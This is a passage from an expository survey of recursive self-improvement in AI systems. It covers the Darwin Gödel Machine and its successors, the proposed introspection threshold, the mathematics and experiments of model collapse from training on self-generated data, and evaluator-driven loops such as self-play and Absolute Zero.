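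After 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14% to 38% on a subset of Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. On the full Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system added tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file, and a procedure that makes several attempts at a task and has another model choose the best.

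Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested versions of the system with one feature removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the original agent made every change, scores still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot. Ordinary search with a fixed improver therefore accounts for more than half of the gain, and letting the improver change added another 11 and 10 points. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, so chance alone probably does not explain the difference. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent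 made every change, which is more direct evidence that the improvers got better.

How well the gains transfer to other language models depends on the benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the search, the improved program raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, where the search had used a different model, the improved program with Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Some of the changes may therefore have compensated for one model's weaknesses.

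### Successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wang and colleagues, changes how the system chooses parents. An agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be, so the system pools the agent's results with those of all its descendants. Suppose one agent passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 20 of 60, for a pooled rate of 37%, while another passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 30 of 50, for a pooled rate of 57%. The system would favor the second agent as a parent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes this as an approximation to the Gödel machine, whose target theorem also accounts for later rewrites.

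*Hyperagents* removes a different restriction, the handwritten step that decides what to change, which was specific to coding in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the agents rewrite this step along with the rest of the program. On predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, the agents' median test score reached 0.710, compared with zero for the original system and 0.590 for a version that researchers adapted by hand. The difference from the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant, and part of the increase from zero came from learning to answer in the required format.

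The researchers then tested whether the agents had become better at improving agents. They took the part that makes the changes from runs on paper review and robotics, kept it unchanged, and gave it 50 attempts at a new task, building an agent that grades mathematics solutions. The original version's median improvement was zero, while the evolved versions made substantial gains. During the earlier runs, the agents had added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. These additions extended their self-representation, which remained useful on the new task.

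*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) also lets agents improve some of the evaluators. It divides the search into periods. Within each period, one unchanging AI reviewer grades the code that the agents write. A rival reviewer can replace it at the end of the period only by scoring higher on a fixed set of examples with known answers. After a replacement, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old reviewer.

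On DeepSWE, a benchmark of software tasks, the resulting agent passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a system with fixed evaluators. Both used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 28 tasks, which would make the difference two tasks. About 83% of the accepted edits changed code that the coder and the reviewer both used, so work on one often affected the other.

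The systems differ in what they read about themselves and what they can change:

| System | What it reads about itself | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (theory only) | Hardware description, initial code, current state | All of its software | The hardware's basic rules, unless it builds new hardware |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its code; logs, through a separate model | Tools and working procedures | Model weights, the step that reads the logs, parent selection, benchmarks |
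| *Hyperagents* | Its code, earlier agents and their results | The part that solves tasks and the part that makes changes | Model weights, evaluation, parent selection in the main experiments |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Its code and results on training tasks | Coders, reviewers and the part that makes changes | Model weights, scoring program, examples with known answers |

Every system on this list that researchers have built keeps the language model's weights fixed. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang estimate that the weights are orders of magnitude too large for a model to take in at once as text. But a system could change the weights without reading them, by rewriting the program that trains the model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left this for future work because training is expensive.

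Changing the program around a model can improve performance a lot, even with fixed weights. Phil Schmid's blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that worked for 17 hours, for about $50, on the code around the language model Kimi K3. The system went from solving 69 of 89 benchmark tasks to solving 79. As Schmid points out, this does not show that the changed system was any better at finding the next improvement.

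### Is a self-representation necessary?

A system can improve without understanding its own design. Natural selection has produced complex organisms, although nothing reads their design and decides what to change. Mutations alter genomes at random, and the environment affects which organisms leave descendants. This process may also be recursive, since Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe evolution as tending towards a greater capacity to evolve.

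Heredity still requires information that can be copied. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang explain that von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a tape that describes all three. The constructor follows the tape to build a new machine, and the copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it. Offspring inherit a random change if it affects only an extra part of the machine, but the line dies out if the change damages one of the three basic parts. The automaton uses its self-representation to build its successor, but not to work out which changes would be improvements.

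Without this kind of analysis, a very large number of changes fail. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, nearly half of the new agents lost the ability to edit code, even though their parents could read the program they were changing. Random edits to a Python program would presumably break it far more often. A self-representation that the system can analyse therefore reduces the number of trials it needs. When each trial takes a lot of compute, such as training a new language model, that reduction could decide whether a loop is feasible.

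Two programs that modify each other are a harder case. Suppose programs A and B can each read and edit the other's code but not their own. A improves B's search method, the improved B finds a better method for A, and so on. If each program needs less and less computation to make comparable improvements, the pair meets Sunehag's test for recursive gain, although neither program has a self-representation.

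Taken as one system, however, A and B do have a self-representation, because each holds the description of the other. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) draws the same distinction for machine learning. When an outside trainer alters a model, the model has not modified itself, but a system that includes the trainer has. Deliberate redesign therefore requires whatever makes the change to have information about the thing it changes, but the two do not have to be the same program.

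Yampolskiy also asks what the "self" refers to after many rewrites. Having the same goals is one possible answer, though a Gödel machine may replace its utility function if the old one favors the change. Its versions are connected because each has proved, by its own standard, that the next is better. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents are connected by descent, since each began as an edited copy of another. They also all use the same language model, which they cannot change.

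The loop can run even if no one has decided which of these counts as the same self, as long as the self-representation stays up to date. A Gödel machine can update its self-representation by reading its current memory, and the Darwin Gödel Machine passes each new agent's code on to the next round.

### The proposed introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue for a much stronger requirement. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself recursively without human help only if it can introspect, which they define as simulating its own operation. They take the idea from von Neumann's critical size, below which automata build only simpler automata. They expect AI systems below the introspection threshold to accumulate errors and stop improving.

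Their mathematics starts from a result that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Kleene proved that for any procedure f that turns one program into another and always finishes, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e), so e acts as if it had access to its own code. If f(p) is a program that prints the text of p, then e prints its own text and is called a quine. If f(p) simulates p for up to T steps, then e simulates itself for up to T steps. The limit is necessary because a simulation without one might never finish.

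Zhang, Yuan and Zhang then add a function V, which evaluates the simulation, and a function M, which modifies the code in response. Kleene's theorem gives a program ω such that

φ_ω ≃ φ_{M(V(f_T(ω)))}

where φ stands for what a program computes, ≃ means that the two programs behave identically, and f_T is the simulation for up to T steps. Running ω therefore has the same effect as simulating ω, evaluating the result and changing the code. The output is a new program, which can repeat the process.

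They report two theorems about programs of this type. The first is that such a program can reach any possible source code through a finite series of changes. The second is that any finite, self-contained program that can deliberately direct itself to every possible source code must include a description of its whole body and an interpreter that can read it. The second theorem is the formal basis for saying that introspection is necessary.

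But recursive self-improvement does not require being able to become every possible program. A system that can reach only a small fraction of programs could still improve many times if that fraction includes better ones. Requiring the program to be self-contained also excludes two programs that edit each other, unless they count as one, and requiring direction excludes natural selection. These cases do not contradict the theorem, but they show that it does not set a threshold for self-improvement in general. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also state that meeting the condition does not guarantee better performance, which depends on V and M among other things.

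The construction does not specify where V gets its information. A simulation can show that a new sorting routine takes fewer steps, because the code and the computer's rules determine the answer, but it can show whether a new drug works only if the program already contains an accurate model of the body. A program could meet the formal requirement for introspection and still choose bad changes because its evaluator was wrong about the world.

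Evidence is mixed on whether language models have access to their own workings. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained to predict the first, which suggests some access. Song and colleagues found no such advantage in 21 models' judgments about language. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, who cite Binder and colleagues, conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable self-knowledge.

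They connect this to the fact that many attempts at self-improvement soon stall, but one of their main examples has a simpler explanation, the lack of outside feedback. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models often fail or get worse when they try to correct their own reasoning without such feedback. These models also lacked a full self-representation, so the result cannot show which absence caused the failures. The Darwin Gödel Machine had no access to its model's weights, yet it kept improving over 80 rounds with a benchmark to test its changes. A better test of the threshold would give two systems the same outside feedback and vary only how much each can read about itself.

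Zhang, Yuan and Zhang treat model collapse as a separate obstacle that would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. A text generator might have access to all of its code and weights, but if its successors learned only by imitating its text, that access would add nothing to what they learned.

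## What happens when a model learns only from its own outputs

In an output-only loop, each successor learns only by imitating its predecessor's text. The successor is an exact copy if samples are unlimited and training is perfect, but it tends to lose some of its predecessor's variety when samples are limited. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) derive both results in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, as part of an argument about whether language models can improve themselves.

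### Perfect imitation produces a copy

Let Q(x) be the probability that the predecessor writes a text x, and R(x) the probability that the successor gives it. The successor's *log-loss* on that text is log(1/R(x)), which is small if the successor expected the text and large if it did not. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit: a text with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits. Training tries to minimise the average loss over texts drawn from Q:

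average log-loss = Σ Q(x) log(1/R(x))

Since log(1/R) is the same as log(1/Q) + log(Q/R), this average splits into two sums:

average log-loss = Σ Q(x) log(1/Q(x)) + Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/R(x))

The first sum is the entropy of Q, which measures how unpredictable the predecessor's text is and does not depend on the successor. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(Q‖R), which is the successor's extra loss from having probabilities that differ from Q.

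KL divergence is never negative. For any positive number z, the natural logarithm of z is at most z − 1, and the two are equal only when z = 1. With z = R(x)/Q(x) and natural logarithms, this gives

−KL(Q‖R) = Σ Q(x) ln(R(x)/Q(x)) ≤ Σ Q(x) (R(x)/Q(x) − 1) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

The divergence is zero when R equals Q and positive otherwise, so the best possible successor reproduces its predecessor's distribution exactly.

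Take the text generator that puts Canberra in New Zealand in one passage out of twenty. Here are the scores of three possible successors on its text, counting only whether they get the country right:

| How often the successor makes the mistake | Average log-loss (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.346 | 0.060 |
| 5%, like its predecessor | 0.286 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.310 | 0.024 |

The most accurate successor gets the worst score. More computing power would not help, because it would only bring the successor closer to the 5% error rate.

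The result applies only to what the successor writes. A smaller model that reproduced the same text would be cheaper to run, which is a kind of improvement, but somebody would have to choose the smaller design, because log-loss on the text does not reward it. The result also assumes that the training text is a fair sample of what the predecessor writes. If developers choose the prompts or discard some passages, the successor learns to match a different distribution, which may be better or worse than Q. Zenil and colleagues conclude that whatever moves the successor in a useful direction is part of the loop and needs its own analysis.

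### Limited samples reduce variety

Training always uses a finite number of samples. In the simplest mathematical model of this, each generation is a list of items with probabilities. We draw N samples from it, and each item's share of the sample becomes its probability in the next generation. Then we discard the old data and repeat.

A convenient measure of diversity is the chance that two independent draws give different items:

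V = 1 − Σ qᵢ²

where qᵢ is the probability of item i. With two equally common items, V is 0.5, and with only one item it is 0.

To find V in the next generation, make two draws from it. Each draw copies one of the N samples. With probability 1/N, both copy the same sample, so they are certain to match. Otherwise they copy two separate samples from the old generation, which differ with probability V. On average, then,

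new V = (1 − 1/N) × old V

With N = 100 samples a round, diversity falls by an average of 1% a round. It halves after t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69 rounds, and less than 1% of it is left after 500. With a million samples a round, it takes about 693,000 rounds to halve.

Rare items disappear first. An item with a probability of 1% should appear once in 100 samples on average, but it has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of not appearing at all. If it does not appear, its probability becomes zero, and no later round can bring it back. The chance of losing it by the end of the second round is about 53%. Its average share across all runs stays at 1%, because it often becomes more common in the runs where it survives. Eventually one item replaces all the others, and each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, which is 1% for the rare item.

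The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. If 95% of a model's answers place Canberra in Australia and 5% place it in New Zealand, the mistake eventually dies out in 95% of runs and becomes the only answer in the other 5%. An answer's chance of taking over equals its starting share, whether or not it is true, so a false answer that started at 60% would take over in 60% of runs.

Zenil and colleagues present the resampling result as narrow, since real training does not resample from a list. A neural network can give some probability to a sentence it has never seen, so a fact is not necessarily lost when a sentence stating it is missing from the sample. The network can also produce sentences that no earlier generation would have produced.

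Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that in this model, the number of rounds before only one item is left grows in proportion to N, the number of samples. They say that with as much text as the web contains, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But a rare item, one expected to turn up only once per round, has about a 37% chance of vanishing in a single round, whether N is a hundred or a trillion.

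### The experiment that started the alarm

Concern about model collapse spread widely after Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* in Nature (2024). They defined model collapse as a degenerative process in which data generated by models pollute the training set of the next generation. In early collapse, the model loses information about rare cases in the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variety.

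They describe three sources of error that can add up over generations. The main one is limited sampling, as in the calculation above. Another is a model too simple for the data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. The last is an imperfect training procedure, which can miss the best fit even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

The main experiment began by further training OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. This lowered the model's perplexity on held-out text from 115 to 34. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log-loss per token, so a perplexity of 34 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

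The model then went through the original training set in blocks of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset of the same size, on which the researchers trained the next model, and so on for up to nine generations. They repeated each experiment five times, in two versions:

- With no original data kept for training, the models still learned part of the task but lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points".
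- With a random 10% of the original data mixed in at every generation, there was only minor degradation.

In the published example of failure, the first model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a muddled passage on architecture. From the same prompt, the fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Because language models often repeat themselves, the researchers also tried penalising repetition, but perplexity then doubled compared with the original.

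Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some text that the first model would never have produced. The resampling model predicts the narrowing but not the new errors, because resampling from a list cannot add an item.

Even in the runs without original training data, the prompts came from real text, so those runs were not completely closed. The text was also generated with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random. This narrows the text before any training takes place and may cause some of the damage.

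The mathematical part of the paper makes a stricter assumption. It allows each dataset to mix text from the newest model, the previous dataset and the original data, but then sets the last two shares to zero, so all the text comes from the newest model. The original article misstated which two shares were zero, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected the error the following March in *Author Correction*. Their proof that collapse is inevitable therefore applies to complete replacement of earlier data, while their runs with 10% real data show how much a little outside material can help.

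### Replacing old data and adding to it

Web text remains available after a company trains a model on it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares replacement, in which each generation's text replaces the earlier data, with accumulation, in which it is added to the original data and all earlier generations' text.

They worked out the difference exactly for linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns from T real examples whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². It then produces new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. After n rounds, the expected error is

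with replacement: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

with accumulation: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The first formula comes from earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues. Under replacement, each model keeps the previous model's error and adds a new one of the same size, so the total grows linearly. Under accumulation, the newest batch makes up 1/i of the data in round i, which is half in round 2 and a third in round 3. Its noise moves the model 1/i as far as it would under replacement, and because the error is squared, it adds 1/i² as much error. The sum of these 1/i² terms never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64.

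Gerstgrasser and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which the dataset grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's text. Each round then adds 1/i, and the total still grows without limit, though slowly. With 10 inputs, 111 examples and a noise variance of 1, the errors are:

| Round | Replacement | Growing but fully synthetic | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
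| 10 | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.000 | 0.519 | 0.163 |
| Limit | infinite | infinite | 0.164 |

Real data make up only 1% of the accumulated set by round 100, yet the error has almost stopped growing. Accumulation limits the damage in this setting, but no later model in the table is better than the first.

The researchers also trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each new model was trained from scratch and then generated as much text as the original set contained. Replacing the data made the models worse at every size they tried, while accumulating it kept the loss on test stories level or lowered it slightly. The slight gains may simply reflect the extra training steps that came with a larger dataset. When the researchers used a larger dataset made up only of synthetic stories, the models still got worse, but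 more slowly.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment. They were still an outside source for the small models, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not change as the small models did. A fixed source outside the loop stabilised it, and that source did not need to be human.

The results for other kinds of model were less uniform. For models that generate the shapes of molecules, most of the degradation under replacement came in the first synthetic round, while accumulation kept the error roughly constant over eight rounds. For models that generate faces, replacement eventually made every sample show much the same face. Accumulation preserved the main differences between faces, but glasses and other accessories disappeared, and the error kept rising slowly. Martínez and colleagues had earlier found rapid decline even with accumulation, using a different design and much less data.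 Gerstgrasser and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy.

A third version trains each model on a sample of limited size from all the accumulated data, since companies can't train on all of it. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, consider this the most realistic, because the published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi models suggest that developers reuse old data and add new data. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the error seems to stabilise in this version too, though nobody had proved it when they wrote.

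Vu and colleagues also studied several models that train on each other's text. A model can pick up concepts that were missing from its own data, but the models tend to become more alike. This benefit is consistent with the result on perfect imitation, because another developer's model is an outside source if it learned from different data. If all the models count as one system, the system already contained those concepts.

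*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) extends the analysis to networks of models. A model collapses if there is a path to it from a model that receives nothing from a stable source, because the instability spreads along the path. In one example, a model trains only on synthetic data but does not collapse, because the model that supplies the data learns only from stable sources. The percentage of synthetic text in a training set is therefore a poor guide to whether the model trained on it will collapse.

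### Eight meanings of model collapse

Researchers also disagree about which results count as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, many of which the papers used without stating them:

| Definition | What happens |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic increase in error | Average error on real data rises sharply, often with no stated threshold |
| Any increase in error | The model is worse than one trained on real data alone |
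| Diverging error | Error grows without limit over the rounds |
| Collapsing variance | Variety falls towards zero |
| Changed scaling law | Extra data no longer helps as much as expected |
| Lost or blended modes | Whole categories disappear or merge |
| Lost tails | Rare cases disappear |
| Hallucinated data | The model produces things that the real data would never contain |

The same result can count as collapse under one of these definitions but not another. In the regression example, accumulation raises the error by at most 64%, which is collapse if any increase counts, but not if the error has to grow without limit. Researchers have disagreed about a real experiment in the same way. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a face generator repeatedly on a mixture of real and synthetic images. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, which they called collapse. Gerstgrasser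 and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse.

A single paper can also switch between definitions of collapse. In the OPT-125m experiment, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity rose and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They argue that this counts as collapse only because later models wrote text that the first would never have produced, since the experiment does not show diverging error, lost tails or blended modes. An earlier version of the Nature paper had defined collapse by lost tails and blended modes.

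Shumailov and colleagues proved that if each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the last, the variance shrinks to zero, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The distance grows because the centre of the curve moves a little at random each generation, not because the variance shrinks.

An average over many runs can also mislead, because a few extreme runs may dominate it, and developers can't afford to train a large model many times. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore proposes a definition based on a single run. Under this definition, a model has collapsed if the probability that its parameters are at least some fixed distance from the true values approaches 1 as the rounds continue, however large the samples.

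Schaeffer and colleagues expect the models that companies train on web data to lose some rare cases, but they do not expect error to grow catastrophically or without limit. Their forecast assumes that real data stays available, that synthetic text accumulates alongside it and that filtering keeps improving. Two of the four authors had also worked on the accumulation paper, so their favorable view of it is not an independent check.

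The definition of collapse affects what a critic can conclude about recursive self-improvement. A loop in which error grows without limit cannot keep improving by the same measure. Losing some rare cases is weaker evidence against self-improvement, because a system that forgot a few uncommon words might still get better at designing its successor. The result on perfect imitation does not depend on the definition, because even if nothing collapses by any of the eight, a perfect copy is no better at making improvements than the original.

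### Larger models trained on their own text

Most of the early experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open language models. They could measure perplexity on the original training text because OLMo-2's developers had published it.

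In each of three rounds, the current model wrote a billion tokens, and the researchers continued its training on that text. In one version the model wrote without a prompt, and in the others it continued from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. After each round, they measured perplexity and the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reading and reasoning.

| Model and prompt | Benchmark average, start | After 3 rounds | Perplexity, start | After 3 rounds |
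|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no prompt | 59.9 | 58.6 | 11.04 | 11.84 |
| 7B, 3 tokens | 59.9 | 58.4 | 11.04 | 11.99 |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.0 | 11.04 | 12.01 |
| 13B, no prompt | 65.3 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 10.24 |
| 13B, 3 tokens | 65.3 | 63.1 | 9.61 | 10.07 |
| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 10.12 |

The benchmark average never rose above its starting value, and after three rounds it had fallen in every version, by between 0.9 and 2.2 points. This is a small, slow decline, much milder than the collapse into lists of jackrabbits. Perplexity improved in only one case, when the larger model reached 9.32 after one round without a prompt, and it then got worse in the next two rounds.

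To check that the training settings were not the cause, the researchers trained the same models on a billion tokens from Dolmino, the corpus the developers had used for the next stage of training. The smaller model's average rose to 60.6, compared with 59.7 in the matching run on its own text. The larger model stayed at 65.3 with Dolmino but fell to 64.5 with its own text.

Filtering did not improve the model beyond its starting average either. For one round with the smaller model, the researchers generated three times as much text as they needed and sorted it by perplexity. Training on the third with the lowest perplexity gave an average of 59.8. The middle third gave 59.9, which matched the starting average, and the highest third gave 59.5, the same as no filtering. Perplexity on the original corpus was slightly worse with every filter than without one.

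The filter scored the text using the same model that wrote it. Low perplexity meant only that the model assigned a passage a high probability, which it can also do for its own mistakes. A verifier, by contrast, can reject a passage even when the model assigns it a high probability.

Poor text seems to explain the decline better than loss of diversity does. When GPT-4o compared passages from the smaller model's unprompted text with passages from that model's original training data, it rated the original better 86% of the time in the first round and 98% in the third. Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent relation between benchmark scores and how similar the generated passages were to one another. The resampling calculation also predicts little effect from lost diversity, since drawing a billion samples would remove only a billionth of the diversity each round.

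Some earlier studies of self-training reported improvement, and others reported collapse. The studies that reported improvement usually used strong models, carefully designed prompts or filters, and benchmarks, while those that reported collapse used small models, unguided generation, and perplexity. Any of these differences could have caused the disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues kept the unguided generation but used stronger models and measured both benchmark scores and perplexity, and performance still fell. They conclude that the reported improvements probably came from pipelines designed by people, which "inject external intelligence" into the loop.

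The inference is plausible, but the researchers reached it by elimination. They did not add a carefully designed pipeline to the same OLMo-2 models to see whether scores would rise. They also acknowledge that larger commercial models might behave differently. By the first calculation above, a larger model still should not improve by imitating its own outputs, though it might decline more slowly.

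### A model that predicts growth

One published definition of recursive self-improvement makes the system's own outputs the main input, and it leads to the opposite prediction. *When Your Own Output Becomes Your Training Data* (Ando, 2025) defines "Noise-to-Meaning Recursive Self-Improvement" as a loop in which an agent feeds its outputs back to itself as inputs. Ando argues that once the agent passes a certain threshold, its internal complexity grows without limit.

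The agent has a context C, which is its memory. At each step, it takes some "noise" N based on its earlier outputs, and a function Ψ combines this with the context to produce a "meaning" m. An update rule U then adds the result to the context:

C(t + 1) = U( C(t), Ψ(N(t), C(t)) )

A language model that keeps rereading its notes and adding to them would be a simple example.

The growth theorem uses two more quantities. One is Ω(m), a measure of how much information a meaning integrates, and the other is Γ, the threshold. The theorem has two main premises:

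- whenever the size of the context is above Γ, each new meaning has Ω(m) > Γ;
- each update increases the size of the context by at least δ × Ω(m), where δ is a fixed positive number.

If the context starts above the threshold, it therefore grows by more than δ × Γ at every step. With δ = 0.5 and Γ = 10, that is more than 5 units a step and more than 5,000 units after a thousand steps. The theorem derives this unlimited growth from the second premise, which rules out any update that shrinks the context or leaves it the same size, and not from the agent rereading its own outputs. Any system that adds at least 5 units to its memory at each step would also grow without limit, whatever the units contained.

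Ando allows one exception, where the model always produces the same output and the context can settle into a fixed state. But a fixed state requires an update that leaves the context unchanged, and the growth premise rules out such an update as long as Ω(m) is positive.

The quantity that grows also need not be useful. Ando's simplest choice for Ω is *compression gain*, the length of a text in bits minus its length after a standard program compresses it. Repetitive text compresses best, so a page that repeated one phrase a thousand times would score far higher than a page of varied prose. A collapsed model that kept writing about jackrabbits could therefore score very well. No lossless method can shorten every text, because there are fewer short strings than long ones, so Ando is also wrong to claim that compression saves at least one bit on every non-empty text.

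Ando's loop also differs from the ones in the collapse experiments because its outputs return as context for the agent to read, not as training data for a successor. The two predictions can therefore both be true, since the agent's memory can grow while its contents become more repetitive. Ando presents the model as more general than the Gödel machine because it needs no proof that a change is useful. But in the Gödel machine, that proof connects a change to a better result. Ando's loop has no measure of task performance and no step that rejects a bad addition, so the theorem can guarantee that the memory grows but not that the agent becomes more capable.

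## When an outside evaluator judges what the system produces

Ando's agent adds all of its writing to its memory, but most self-improving systems pass on only the work that an evaluator accepts. How long their gains last depends largely on where the evaluator gets its information.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, survey 1,250 papers and rank evaluators by reliability. Proof checkers and other formal verifiers come first, then running programs and testing them, then learned judges such as reward models, and finally signals from the model itself, such as its confidence or how often its answers agree. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) classifies 45 self-improving systems, of which 31 improve against a target a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key, and 14 against an open one, such as a reward from the environment.

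### Self-play under fixed rules

AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind built to play chess, shogi and Go, learned by playing against itself (self-play). It generated every move in its training data, but the rules of the game decided which moves were legal and who had won. If AlphaZero overrated a weak opening, it lost games with it and training made the opening less likely, whereas a text generator that imitates its own passages has no outside result to correct it.

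The rules of Go fit on a page, so they provide little outside information. They don't specify which moves are good, and working that out takes an enormous amount of computing. Self-play can turn a little outside information into a lot of skill by applying the same rules over and over.

A win against oneself measures only relative strength. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that learned only to beat its previous version would go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, winning every time without getting stronger. Self-play did produce superhuman players in Go. The opponent gets stronger along with the program, so the games become harder even though the rule for winning never changes.

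### Programs, proofs and Absolute Zero

A proof checker such as Lean can serve as the outside evaluator in mathematics, as the rules do in Go. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so a system that invents and proves its own theorems can run indefinitely without accepting a false one. But the checker does not measure whether a theorem is worth proving. A system that earned a point for every new theorem could earn points forever by proving 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on.

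Tests of computer programs are less reliable, because a program can pass them all and still be wrong. The problem gets worse if the model writes the tests too. If it treats every fourth year as a leap year, its program and its test will both count 1900 as a leap year. The wrong program will then pass, even though the computer runs the test correctly. CoSPlay (Chen et al., 2026) tries to deal with this by improving programs and tests together, using each to find faults in the other.

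In Absolute Zero, the model writes the questions but not the answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model both set programming tasks and solve them, while a Python interpreter worked out the correct results. Each task consists of a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. The model learns from three kinds of task:

- deduction: given the program and the input, predict the output;
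- abduction: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it;
- induction: given half of a set of inputs and outputs, with a short description, write a program that also works for the other half.

Suppose the model proposes a program that squares a number and adds up the digits of the result, with 27 as the input. Python runs it, gets 729 and then 18, and stores 18 as the correct output. It discards programs that crash or use certain packages that could harm the computer. It also runs each program twice and discards it if the outputs differ, because a program that depends on chance has no single correct answer.

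The model then tries to solve the task several times, and each correct answer earns a reward of 1. If r is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for having proposed the task is

1 − r, or 0 if r is 0 or 1.

A task that the model solves in two of eight attempts therefore gets a reward of 0.75, one that it solves in six gets 0.25, and one that it always or never solves gets nothing. The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest task that the model solves at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a preference for moderate difficulty.

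Both rewards update the same model, and the process repeats. For each new task, the model takes a few earlier ones as input and tries to write a different one. The researchers supplied only one example at the start, a program that returns its input unchanged, and note that the model could have started without it.

Python supplies the correct output from outside the model. A model that wrongly believed 27 squared was 739 could still propose the same task, and Python would still return 18. That result also determines how difficult the task appears to be, so both rewards depend on Python. "Zero data" describes only this stage of training, because the Qwen2.5 models that Zhao and colleagues started from had already learned from large amounts of existing text and code.

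The main results, on tests that people wrote, were:

| 7-billion-parameter model | Curated examples in this stage | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, before | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5, after Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, before | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 (mathematics) | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
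| CodeR1 | 12,000 (coding) | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |

The coder version had the highest average of the models compared, but it led by only 1.8 points overall and 0.3 in coding. Open-Reasoner-Zero was better at mathematics. The transfer from programming to mathematics is more striking. Absolute Zero trained only on programming tasks, yet its mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Models trained on human coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

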